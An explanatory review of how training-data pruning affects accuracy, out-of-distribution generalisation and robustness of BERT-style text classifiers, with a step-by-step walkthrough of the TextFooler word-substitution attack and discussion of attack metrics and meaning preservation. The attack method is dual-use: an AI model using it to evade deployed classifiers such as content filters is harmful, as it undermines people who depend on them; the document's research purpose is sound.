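# Training data pruning and the trade-off between adversarial robustness and generalisation in text classifiers

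## Pruning, generalisation and word-substitution attacks

Training data pruning means removing examples from a training set, by a rule or a score, before training the final model on the rest. In text classification, which sorts texts into categories, researchers want to know whether a model trained on the smaller set still labels ordinary texts correctly, how well it handles texts from other sources, and how well it resists an attacker who swaps words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. A gain on one of these measures often comes with a loss on another, and published results conflict on whether pruning raises or lowers them.

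Most of the experiments start from BERT, a neural network first trained to fill in hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. The base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, or adjustable numbers. Researchers turn it into a classifier by adding a small output layer that produces a confidence for each category, then training the whole network further on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. This second stage, called fine-tuning, is short. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made two passes over AG News, a collection of 120,000 news items in four topics, and their model then labelled 94.57% of the test items correctly.

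That run took 19 minutes, so saving computation is a weak reason to prune for ordinary fine-tuning. It is a stronger reason for adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs perturbed to raise its loss (the penalty for wrong or unsure answers). One version took Hauser and colleagues 160 hours on the same data. Researchers also prune to remove redundant examples. If a thousand reviews all show that "excellent" is praise, removing most of them may hardly change clean accuracy. Two other aims are to remove wrong labels and to weaken shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in one dataset but are not part of the task. A single rule may not serve both aims. Examples that contain a shortcut tend to be easy for a model and mislabelled examples tend to be hard, so discarding the easy ones raises the proportion of wrong labels in the remaining data.

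Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts, from the same source as the training data, that the model labels correctly. Out-of-distribution accuracy is the same share on texts for the same task from a different source. Both can be measured on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It has separate evaluation sets for the kinds of writing in the training data and for other kinds. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) reports that a fine-tuned BERT scored 83.9% on the familiar kinds and 84.1% on the others, so the change of genre did not lower its accuracy. Test sets built so that a known shortcut fails also count as out-of-distribution, but they are much harder than a change of genre.

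### How TextFooler changes an answer

A word-substitution attack automatically searches for word replacements that change the classifier's answer but are meant to preserve the text's meaning. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) define a set of allowed words for each position in a text, including the original word. The allowed rewrites are all the texts that take each word from its position's set, and a model is robust on a text only if it labels every allowed rewrite correctly. With their sets, the median review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews, has 10³¹ allowed rewrites, too many for any search to cover. A failed attack may therefore have missed a successful rewrite, so the accuracy a model keeps under attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case accuracy.

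TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced, needs no access to the inside of the classifier. It submits texts and reads off the predicted label and the confidences. Take an invented sentence, "A warm and funny film about growing old", and suppose that a sentiment classifier labels it positive with confidence 0.97. (The confidences in this example are invented too.)

The attack first ranks the words. It deletes each one in turn and records the fall in confidence in the true label Y:

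I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the word's score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. Deleting "funny" lowers confidence in the original label to 0.71, giving a score of 0.26, and deleting "warm" lowers it to 0.83, giving a score of 0.14. The other words have little effect. The attack excludes "a", "and" and "about" because they are on a list of function words.

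It then looks for up to 50 synonyms of the top word in a space of word vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart. Jin and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.7, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Hauser and colleagues, who tested a later implementation, list a minimum of 0.5. For "funny", the search might return "amusing", "hilarious", "comical", "humour" and "odd".

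The candidates then go through two filters. The first keeps only words with the same part of speech as the word being replaced, which removes the noun "humour". The second puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector, to compare the result with the text before that change. It removes candidates that fall below a set similarity; suppose "odd" is one of them.

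TextFooler now runs the classifier on the remaining candidates. "Hilarious" gives a confidence of 0.95, "amusing" 0.92 and "comical" 0.74. None of them flips the label, so the attack keeps "comical", which lowers the confidence most, and moves on to "warm". Here "hot" gives 0.66, "lukewarm" 0.41 and "tepid" 0.35. The last two bring the confidence below one half, and the attack picks whichever leaves the sentence more similar to the original, say "lukewarm". It has used 15 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and six for the candidates. The classifier now labels "A lukewarm and comical film about growing old" as negative. This may not be a mistake, since a human reader might also label the sentence negative.

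Jin and colleagues ran the word-substitution attack on 1,000 IMDB reviews and reduced BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%, changing 6.1% of the words and using 1,134 queries per review on average. On AG News, accuracy fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, but the attack changed 22% of the words. When they dropped the ranking step and replaced the same proportion of words at random positions, the AG News model still scored 80.8%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore comes from a few decisive words. Which words are decisive depends on the training examples, and this is the main reason to expect pruning to affect robustness.

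A feature is robust if it still predicts the label after the allowed perturbations, and non-robust otherwise. A robust feature can still be a shortcut that fails on other data. For example, if the positive reviews on one website all mention a star rating in digits, synonym swaps won't change that pattern, but it is useless on another website. A model that relies on such patterns can therefore be hard to attack and still do badly out of distribution.

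Two other attacks use BERT to generate candidate words. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words by masking them instead of deleting them, then takes replacements from BERT's predictions for each position, with the original word left in the input. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the word and fills the gap with BERT's predictions, filtered by sentence similarity and part of speech. Some versions of BAE also insert new words.

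### The measures of robustness

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven defences under common attack settings, using the usual measures. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test examples still classified correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack overturns. The number of queries is the average number of texts the attack submits to the classifier per example; a higher number means the attack takes more effort.

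The first two convert into each other if the clean accuracy is known:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

In *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) trained a BERT model on a full set of film-review sentences. Its accuracy was 92.1% on clean text and 6.1% under TextFooler, which gives an attack success rate of 1 − 6.1/92.1, or 93.4%. This formula is exact only when both accuracies come from the same texts. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attacks on 1,000 texts from it. Their plain BERT on AG News had 94.5% clean accuracy and 19.1% under attack, so the formula gives a success rate of 79.8%, while their table reports 79.6%.

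The choice of robustness measure can determine whether pruning appears to help. Suppose that a model trained on all the data has 90% clean accuracy and 30% accuracy under attack, while one trained on pruned data has 75% and 30%. Both classify the same number of texts correctly under attack, but the attack success rate falls from 67% to 60% because the second model had fewer correct answers to overturn. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts successes only among correctly classified texts to keep clean accuracy from confounding the result, and *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) uses the same denominator. This removes one distortion, but a model can then improve its score by misclassifying the clean texts that were easiest to attack. Evaluations therefore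 need to report both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

The names of the metrics can be confusing. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "adversarial accuracy" as 100 minus the attack's success rate. If the success rate counts only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, the model with 6.1% accuracy under attack has an adversarial accuracy of 6.6%. The paper also notes that accuracy is higher when the attacker is allowed fewer queries, and that the field had no established protocol for setting this limit. Li and colleagues allowed 50 queries per word of text and let an attack change at most 30% of the words in an AG News text and 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews.

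One of their results shows that accuracy under attack depends partly on how well the attack can search. SAFER is a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. On AG News, its accuracy under TextFooler was 31.8% when it averaged the outputs and 78.6% when it took a majority vote, while its clean accuracy was 94.3% in both cases. Voting pushes the reported confidences towards all or nothing, so an attack that relies on small falls in confidence has little to guide it. The higher accuracy therefore reflects a worse search, and doesn't show that fewer damaging rewrites existed. The same could happen when comparing two ordinary classifiers if one gives more extreme confidences.

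### Whether the attacks preserve meaning

Jin and colleagues asked human judges to compare 100 film-review sentences with their TextFooler rewrites. The judges rated each pair as similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average was 0.91. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected that people may call two texts similar just because they differ by a few words. They instead asked judges whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28, closer to "not sure" than to "agree". One rewrite changed a "riveting" film that offered a "romantic ride" into a "baffling" one with a "sappy motorbike".

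They then rebuilt the attack with the same search and stricter filters. They used further human ratings to set a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The table gives their results for BERT before and after the change.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
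|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (film-review sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity reduces attack success the most. Removing it raises success on MR from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% when the sentence filter is removed and 11.6% when the grammar checker is removed. However, Hauser and colleagues point out that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude many replacements that their own raters accepted, so the low figures on the right probably understate how often an acceptable rewrite would fool the model.

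Hauser and colleagues make the strongest claim, that between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks they analysed do not preserve meaning. They ran four attacks (TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the dictionary WordNet) on BERT models for AG News and Yelp. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 word pairs without context and another 100 replacements in an 11-word window of text. The workers rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that each change preserved the meaning. With context, TextFooler's replacements averaged 3.47 and BAE's 1.85, and only 24% of TextFooler's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree").

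These are ratings of single replacements, and most attacks make several. To get from one to the other, Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every replacement in it passes the threshold, and they estimate the share of valid attacks as

p(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · q^i

where p(i) is the probability that an attack changes i words and q is the share of replacements that pass. With q at 0.24, an attack that changes two words is valid about 6% of the time, and one that changes three words about 1.4%. Averaged over the actual numbers of changes, the estimate is around 4% for TextFooler, a little less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

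The 96% to 99% figure comes from a calculation, not from raters' judgements of whole texts. The formula treats replacements as independent, and Hauser and colleagues argue that this overestimates the share of valid attacks, mainly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. They do not discuss the possibility that acceptable replacements cluster, with some texts getting mostly good synonyms and others mostly bad ones. If they do, multiplying the average rate underestimates the share of valid attacks. Even with perfect clustering, though, only about a quarter of TextFooler's attacks would be valid, so the conclusion that most of these rewrites alter the meaning seems safe.

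An attack can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. A review can lose much of its sense and still be clearly hostile, and a classifier that then calls it favourable has made an error. Garg and Ramakrishnan had annotators label the sentiment of original and attacked texts in three datasets. The annotators matched the true label on 90% to 96% of the originals and on 79% to 83% of the texts rewritten by the TextFooler attack. By that standard, most of the predictions that the attack changed are real errors, although the rewrites are in rather strange English, with rare words in place of common ones. Hauser and colleagues found that the median word TextFooler removed occurs 736 times in the AG News training set, while the median word it inserted occurs 18 times.

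Some rewrites fail even the weaker requirement. BERT can fill a gap fluently with the opposite of the original word. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may replace "good" with "bad". Their similarity filter does not always catch this. *Double Perturbation* (2021) shows a BAE output that changes "a bad high school production" to "a great high school production", and the resulting switch to a positive prediction counts as a successful attack.

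This evidence does not rule out such a weakness in BERT. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that people who wrote substitutions by hand needed 10.9 queries on average to find a successful one, while some automatic attacks needed thousands.

### Comparing two models under the same attack

Accuracy under attack is therefore a poor estimate of how often a faithful paraphrase would fool a classifier. Pruning experiments mostly need only to show whether one model is more robust than another, but this comparison requires the same attack and filters for both models. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had a higher success rate than an older attack based on a genetic algorithm, and Morris and colleagues traced the advantage to TextFooler's looser filters. When both attacks used TextFooler's filters, the genetic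 search succeeded on 95.0% of MR sentences and TextFooler's search on 91.1%. With strict filters, they succeeded on 12.0% and 10.6%.

Implementation details also affect attack success rates. TextFooler checks each new version of a text against the previous version, so small changes can add up to a text far from the original. When Hauser and colleagues made the attack compare every version with the original, at the same nominal thresholds, its success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp.

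Hauser and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT with one whose training data they had extended with randomly substituted words. On AG News, with no sentence filter, TextFooler succeeded against 88.79% of texts for the ordinary model and 55.58% for the other. Under their strictest setting, the rates were 7.51% and 4.50%. The second model was more robust at every setting in between as well, but its lead shrank from 33 percentage points to 3. A large difference under the standard attack can therefore correctly show which model is more robust, but give little indication of how large the difference would be under a fair attack.

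The ranking of defences can change with the attack. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, FreeLB++, a strengthened form of adversarial training, still classified 51.5% of AG News texts correctly under TextFooler, against 37.9% for RanMASK, a defence that hides random words. Under BERT-Attack, RanMASK did better, with 49.5% against 41.8% for FreeLB++. A pruning study that used only TextFooler has therefore measured resistance to the kind of near-synonym TextFooler produces, and its ranking may not hold under other attacks.

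The share of invalid rewrites may also differ between the models being compared, because the attack generates new texts for each one. If the attack must replace more words to fool one model, more of that model's errors will be on texts that have lost their original meaning, and the measured gap will understate its real advantage. The average proportion of changed words helps to detect this. Sample size also limits the comparison, since on 1,000 texts chance alone can move an accuracy of 20% by about 2.5 points in either direction.

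## Pruning by difficulty and its effect on accuracy

Most pruning rules rank training examples by how hard they are for a model to classify, then remove either the easiest or the hardest. Several studies tested such rules by measuring accuracy without running a word-substitution attack. Their results are still relevant to robustness because accuracy under attack cannot exceed accuracy on the same texts before the attack. A rule that lowers clean accuracy therefore lowers the highest accuracy possible under attack by the same amount.

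One study found that a classifier did better on new data without its easiest training examples, another found that it did better without some of its hardest, and a third found almost no benefit from removing either. The studies measured difficulty differently and used very different data.

### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, measured difficulty by following a model through training. After each epoch (one pass over the training set) they recorded p, the probability that the model gave to an example's true label. Over E epochs, this gives three scores for every example:

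confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ pₑ

variability: σ = √[(1/E) Σ (pₑ − μ)²]

correctness: the number of epochs in which the model predicts the true label, divided by E

Suppose a two-category classifier assigns the true label of one review probabilities of 0.35, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.55 over five epochs. The confidence is the mean of these, 3.00/5, or 0.60. The variability is their standard deviation. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.235, so the variability is √(0.235/5), or about 0.22. The model is right in the three epochs where the probability is above 0.5. The table compares this review with two others, and all three are invented.

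| Example | p in epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.35, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.0 |

A data map plots confidence against variability. (Zheng and colleagues later drew a similar map from the loss on perturbed inputs, which sorts examples by robustness instead of difficulty.) Easy examples have the highest confidence, hard examples the lowest, and ambiguous examples the highest variability. Because p lies between 0 and 1, variability cannot exceed √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the confidence. That limit is 0.17 when confidence is 0.97 and 0.5 when it is 0.5, so a subset of highly ambiguous examples contains hardly any of the easiest ones. It can share many examples with the hard subset, however, since a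 review with a confidence of 0.3 may also have high variability. Similar results for the ambiguous and hard subsets are therefore not independent evidence.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained new models on the ambiguous, hard and easy thirds of a dataset and on a random third. These subsets were the same size, so size cannot explain the differences between them. The ambiguous third gave the best out-of-distribution accuracy overall. It tended to beat even the full training set on those tests, though its clean accuracy was slightly lower. The hard third also did well on some tests, although the lowest-confidence examples include many with wrong labels. The easy third tended to do worse than the random one. For one comparison, the paper reports the best of three runs instead of the average, which favours any subset whose results vary a lot between runs.

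Cutting the ambiguous subset further, to the most ambiguous 17% of the data or less, stopped the model from learning the task. Putting some easy examples back fixed this, so the model needs some easy examples even though any single one may be redundant. This is likely because easy examples agree with one another. A new output layer starts from random values, and thousands of plain reviews that use "excellent" as praise all push it in the same direction. Ambiguous examples are selected because the model's predictions on them fluctuate during training, so their effects partly cancel, and a small set of them may never move the model away from guessing.

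Sar-Shalom and Schwartz (2023), in *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics*, repeated the experiment with the ambiguous third on DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT. They used six datasets. SNLI and ANLI contain sentence pairs for inference, and the ANLI annotators wrote theirs to fool existing models. In αNLI, the model chooses the better explanation of two events, in WinoGrande the noun a pronoun refers to, and in HellaSwag the most likely continuation of a text. BoolQ contains yes/no questions. They measured each model's out-of-distribution accuracy on the other datasets in its group, and the table gives the mean where there are two. Every figure is an average of five runs.

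| Training set | Clean accuracy, all data | Clean accuracy, ambiguous third | Out-of-distribution accuracy, all data | Out-of-distribution accuracy, ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.9% | 91.0% | 32.2% | 33.7% |
| ANLI | 55.4% | 51.2% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| αNLI | 86.4% | 86.3% | 66.5% | 68.4% |
| WinoGrande | 84.0% | 80.7% | 67.6% | 68.3% |
| HellaSwag | 42.7% | 42.8% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
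| BoolQ | 87.0% | 63.8% | no test | no test |

Clean accuracy fell on five of the six datasets and out-of-distribution accuracy rose on four of five, which matches the earlier result, but two of those four gains mean little. One involves a score of 33.7% on a task with three labels, which is about what guessing would give. The other comes from the HellaSwag models, which look badly trained because they scored 42.7% on HellaSwag, while a model trained on αNLI scored 68.7% on it. The remaining out-of-distribution changes were gains of 1.9 points for αNLI and 0.7 for WinoGrande, and a loss of 3.4 for ANLI.

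The fall on BoolQ, from 87.0% to 63.8%, resembles the breakdown that Swayamdipta and colleagues saw with small subsets. BoolQ has only 9,427 training questions, so the ambiguous third contains about 3,100. An average of 63.8% could also come from a mixture of good runs and complete failures. The number of examples that remain probably matters more than the percentage removed, so a pruning rule that is safe on half a million sentence pairs may leave too few examples in a small dataset.

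Sar-Shalom and Schwartz did not compare against a random third of the data in this experiment, so the losses could come from having less data. The gains are harder to explain that way, since a smaller random sample rarely does better than the full dataset.

### Whether one model's scores serve another

Scoring a dataset takes about as much computation as training the final model, so pruning by these scores saves computation only if the scores can be reused to train other models. Scores that depend heavily on one model may not be worth reusing.

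Sar-Shalom and Schwartz tested a gentler method than pruning, in which they kept the whole training set and repeated its most ambiguous quarter. They also changed how they computed the ambiguity scores. Once a model has seen an example, it is more likely to predict its label the next time, so they ran five separate one-epoch trainings and reset the model after each. When they used DeBERTa to compute the scores and trained a fresh copy of it on the reweighted data, accuracy rose on all 14 tests, by an average of 0.35 points on clean data and 0.95 points out of distribution.

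Sar-Shalom and Schwartz then used DeBERTa's scores to train ELECTRA, a model with a different pre-training method. The average gains shrank to 0.20 and 0.33 points, and accuracy rose on nine of the 14 tests. Clean accuracy rose on five of the six datasets, but out-of-distribution accuracy rose on four tests and fell on four. Most of the average gain came from two tests on HellaSwag. For DeBERTa alone, they treated each test as a coin toss and put the probability of 14 gains at 0.00006. The same calculation gives 0.21 for nine or more gains, so chance could easily have produced the ELECTRA result.

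The experiment did not include scores computed with ELECTRA itself, so it does not show how much worse DeBERTa's scores work for ELECTRA than its own would. Repeating examples is also less risky than removing them. If DeBERTa's scores are wrong for ELECTRA, repetition still shows ELECTRA every example at least once, whereas a pruned set may lack examples it needs.

### The SQuAD null result

Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, applied the same scores to SQuAD. In SQuAD, a model must mark the words in a short passage that answer a question, so the task is not classification in the usual sense. Mandal used ELECTRA-small and divided the training questions into easy, ambiguous and hard thirds. He also trained on a random third as a control.

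Mandal tested his model with AddSent, which adds a distracting sentence to each passage. One passage explains that the Denver Broncos won the Super Bowl in 2016, and the question asks in which year they won it for the third time. The added sentence says that "the Dallas Buccaneers secured a Champ Bowl title" for the third time in 1990. The model answered 2016 on the original passage but 1990 on the altered one. Unlike word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler, AddSent leaves the existing text unchanged, including the right answer. It tests whether the model can tell a relevant sentence from one that only shares words with the question, so its results do not predict resistance to TextFooler.

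A related test, AddOneSent, adds a randomly chosen sentence that a person has approved. Mandal's captions for the two sets of results appear to be swapped, because the full-data scores under each caption match those he reports earlier for the other test. The table switches them back. Each cell gives exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, followed by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

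| Training data | SQuAD validation set | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.3 / 86.1 | 53.7 / 60.7 | 63.1 / 70.3 |
| Random third | 73.7 / 82.7 | 48.0 / 55.1 | 58.4 / 66.0 |
| Easy third | 73.0 / 81.0 | 46.6 / 52.3 | 56.6 / 63.4 |
| Ambiguous third | 73.2 / 81.6 | 45.7 / 51.9 | 56.6 / 63.5 |
| Hard third | 67.3 / 80.3 | 45.7 / 56.6 | 53.7 / 65.5 |

The random third does better in 17 of its 18 comparisons. The exception is F1 on AddSent, where the hard third scores 1.4 points higher, although its exact match is 2.3 points lower. On the validation set, too, the hard third has an unusually wide gap between exact match and F1. This suggests that the model trained on it finds roughly the right place but marks too many or too few words, perhaps because annotators disagreed about where the answer ends for many hard questions in SQuAD. Mandal trained each model once, so differences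 of a point or two may be noise.

Mandal's result conflicts directly with an experiment by Swayamdipta and colleagues, in which selecting examples by the same scores helped on adversarial SQuAD data. That experiment used QNLI, which recasts SQuAD as classifying whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The source of the questions therefore cannot explain why the method failed for Mandal.

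Mandal offers two explanations but tested neither. Shortcuts in SQuAD may be subtler than those in SNLI, where a negation often signals a contradiction, so removing easy examples may not remove them. The confidence scores also vary more on SQuAD, which he thinks makes the groups harder to separate. His model was much smaller than the ones in the earlier study, and he did not train it on subsets of SNLI to see whether the method works for a model of that size. He also does not explain how he combined the model's predictions for the start and end of an answer into one confidence score. Given these gaps, the null result is a good reason not to assume that the method carries over to question answering, but it is only weak evidence against using it in classification.

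### Sexism detection

The advice changes for a dataset in which one class is rare. In *Enhancing Training Data Quality through Influence Scores for Generalizable Classification*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025) pruned Call Me Sexist But, a collection of statements and tweets. Their training portion has 8,272 non-sexist texts and 1,269 sexist ones. Some of the non-sexist texts are counterfactuals, which people made by changing a few words in a sexist text so that it was no longer sexist.

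They used two measures of difficulty. The error L2-norm (EL2N) is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct answer:

EL2N(x) = ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) lists the probabilities for all categories, and y has a 1 for the true label and a 0 elsewhere. With two categories, the score reduces to √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the true label. Higher scores mean harder texts. For example, a text with p = 0.6 scores 0.57.

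Pointwise V-information (PVI) measures how much the text helps the model to predict the label. It needs two models, g′, trained normally, and g, trained on empty texts with the same labels:

PVI(x) = log₂ g′[x](y) − log₂ g[∅](y)

Since g is trained without the texts, it can only learn how common each label is. About 13% of the training texts are sexist, so once it has learned this, g gives the sexist label a probability of 0.13. If g′ gives the correct label a probability of 0.6, the PVI is −0.74 + 2.91, or about 2.2, for a sexist text and −0.74 + 0.21, or about −0.5, for a non-sexist one. Higher values mean easier texts, and a negative value means that the model gave the correct label a lower probability with the text than without it.

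With a single PVI cutoff for the whole dataset, nearly every non-sexist text would count as harder than the typical sexist one, so Bandyopadhyay and colleagues ranked the texts within each class. Within a class, EL2N and PVI depend only on p, and they would rank texts in the same order if they used the same probabilities. Their rankings differ because EL2N uses probabilities from the early epochs and PVI uses those from the trained model. Neither score measures variability, so an ambiguous text falls in the middle of the ranking.

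Bandyopadhyay and colleagues removed 15%, 30%, 60% or some intermediate share of the texts. One set of experiments removed equal proportions of both classes, trying every combination of easy and hard texts. Another removed only non-sexist texts. They tested the models on held-out texts from the same collection and on three outside datasets: EXIST, EDOS and the part of HateCheck about women. They measured macro-F1, which averages the two classes' F1 scores so that the rare class counts as much as the common one. The table shows the results after pruning 30% by EL2N, with a dagger marking a statistically significant gain over the unpruned model.

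| Removed from training | BERT, clean | BERT, EXIST | BERT, EDOS | RoBERTa, clean | RoBERTa, EXIST | RoBERTa, EDOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.4 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 82.0 | 48.5 | 60.5 |
| Random texts | 63.6 | 36.6 | 48.5 | 76.9 | 42.6 | 55.8 |
| Easy texts of both classes | 52.9 | 35.9 | 43.0 | 73.4 | 40.2 | 56.2 |
| Hard texts of both classes | 76.6 | 52.8† | 59.3† | 79.5 | 61.2† | 60.5 |
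| Easy sexist, hard non-sexist | 78.2 | 58.2† | 61.4† | 78.8 | 64.5† | 59.6 |
| Hard sexist, easy non-sexist | 66.2 | 36.9 | 50.5 | 81.7 | 45.4 | 58.6 |

Removing hard texts from both classes improved BERT's results on all three tests in the table. On clean data, the gain was significant at 15% pruning with EL2N (78.4) and at 30% with PVI (78.8). RoBERTa, which shares BERT's design but had more pre-training, gained 12.7 points on EXIST but lost 2.5 on clean data, a large fall given that its clean scores varied by only about 0.2 between runs. Neither model improved significantly on HateCheck.

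The significance tests compare each pruned model with the unpruned one, not with the random control. The unpruned model is harder to beat here, so this choice does not inflate the gains. A bigger concern is that the main table for BERT contains 126 such comparisons, with no mention of a correction for multiple comparisons. At the 5% level, about six would be significant by chance. Seventeen are significant, all in rows where the researchers removed hard non-sexist texts, and chance results would not cluster this way. The count gives less support to their conclusion that EL2N works better than PVI, since nine of the 17 are for EL2N and eight are for PVI. They mark nothing at 60% as significant, not even RoBERTa's rise on EXIST from 48.5 to 65.3, so they may not have tested those results.

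A classifier that always predicts "non-sexist" would get a macro-F1 of about 46 on the clean test, 34 on EXIST and 43 on EDOS, which gives a baseline for the low scores in the table. BERT trained without easy texts scored exactly 43.0 on EDOS in every run, so it had almost certainly stopped detecting sexism. This looks like the failure that Swayamdipta and colleagues saw when they removed too many easy examples. The training settings made it more likely. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, far below the usual range for BERT, and kept the number of epochs at five, so removing texts also reduced the amount of training. With 60% of the texts removed, even random pruning left RoBERTa at 46.4 on the clean test. Training every model for the same number of steps, as Sar-Shalom and Schwartz did, would have separated the effect of fewer examples from the effect of less training.

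### Shortcuts on both sides of the difficulty ranking

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues looked for shortcuts by fitting a grammar to the training texts and identifying phrase patterns that correlated with the sexist label, such as "women should", "than men" and "a girl". These patterns appeared in the easy sexist texts and in the hard non-sexist ones.

The same shortcut explains both. "Women are more easily influenced than men are" has a typical sexist pattern and is labelled sexist, so a model that relies on the pattern classifies it correctly. The model misclassifies the non-sexist text "Men are just as easily influenced by others as women are", which also compares women with men. Its EL2N of 0.998 corresponds to a probability of only 0.29 for the true label. Most of the hardest non-sexist texts are counterfactuals of this kind. The hardest sexist texts, by contrast, include tweets about a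 television cooking contest that contain misspellings, hashtags or insults that make little sense without context.

Hard non-sexist texts are therefore the evidence against the shortcut, and removing them should make a model rely on it more. Yet results on other datasets improved. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues argue that removing texts near the boundary separates the classes more clearly, and they cite earlier criticism that models learn little from counterfactuals with minimal edits. The shortcut may also work on EXIST and EDOS. If most comparisons of men and women there are sexist, a model that relies on the pattern will score well without processing the sentence's meaning. HateCheck consists of handmade cases designed to expose such mistakes, and the gains there were not significant.

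Pruning may also have made the models more likely to answer "sexist". On EXIST, where 48% of the texts are sexist, the unpruned BERT scored about the same as a model that always answers "non-sexist", so flagging more of the sexist texts could raise its score considerably. When the researchers removed only hard non-sexist texts and raised the pruning rate from 15% to 60%, BERT's score on EXIST stayed high, at 56.3, but its score on EDOS fell from 61.0 to 36.2. Only 24% of EDOS is sexist, so a model that flags too many texts does badly there. Class balance alone does not explain the high EXIST score, because removing the same number of easy non-sexist texts left the score at 34.7. Lowering the confidence needed for a "sexist" answer in the unpruned model might have achieved part of the gain, but the study did not test this.

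There is less evidence for removing easy sexist texts, which also carry the shortcut. Removing them helped only when hard non-sexist texts were also removed, and no experiment removed sexist texts alone. With EL2N, removing easy sexist texts scored higher on EXIST than removing hard sexist ones at 30% (58.2 against 52.8), but lower at 15% (43.9 against 51.6).

### When each kind of removal helped

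Removing hard examples can reduce accuracy in ways that don't show up on an ordinary test set. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, used confidence scores from RoBERTa-base to remove the hardest 21% of MultiNLI, then trained RoBERTa-large on the rest. On the hardest part of the evaluation set, chosen with the same scores, its accuracy was 51.7%, compared with 59.5% after removing a random 21% and 59.9% with all the data. On three other datasets, the pruned model scored 3.9 to 9.9 points below its random control. The smaller model's scores were thus good enough to identify examples that the larger one needed.

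These test examples came from the same source as the training data, so the loss is in clean accuracy on a difficult subset, not in out-of-distribution accuracy. Some of the examples probably have wrong labels, so a prediction that differs from the label is not always a mistake. But wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain a loss of nearly eight points compared with a random set of the same size.

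Removing easy examples mainly improved out-of-distribution accuracy, and mainly when a strong pre-trained model had enough data left to learn the task. The obvious explanation is that pruning removes shortcuts, which tend to occur in easy examples. The ANLI results fit this explanation. Its annotators wrote examples that existing models got wrong, which should have left fewer shortcuts to remove, and keeping only the ambiguous third lowered accuracy both in and out of distribution. The WinoGrande and αNLI results fit less well, because out-of-distribution scores rose even though the datasets' creators had already filtered them to remove shortcuts. AFLite, which discards examples a linear classifier can solve, goes much further in removing easy examples.

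Removing hard examples helped on the sexism data, where most of the hard texts were unclear tweets or artificial counterfactuals and the model had trouble learning the rare class. Even in sexism detection, the benefit depended on what the hard texts were. An earlier study by the same group, using a mixture of sexism datasets, found that removing up to half of the hardest examples did not change performance on either familiar or outside data.

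On SQuAD, neither the easiest nor the hardest questions were a better training set than a random sample. The easiest examples in a dataset can include clear statements of the task, duplicates and shortcuts, while the hardest can include valuable counterexamples and wrong labels. Finding out which of these a dataset contains requires reading the examples, and measuring the effect of removing them requires a comparison with training on a random set of the same size as the pruned one.

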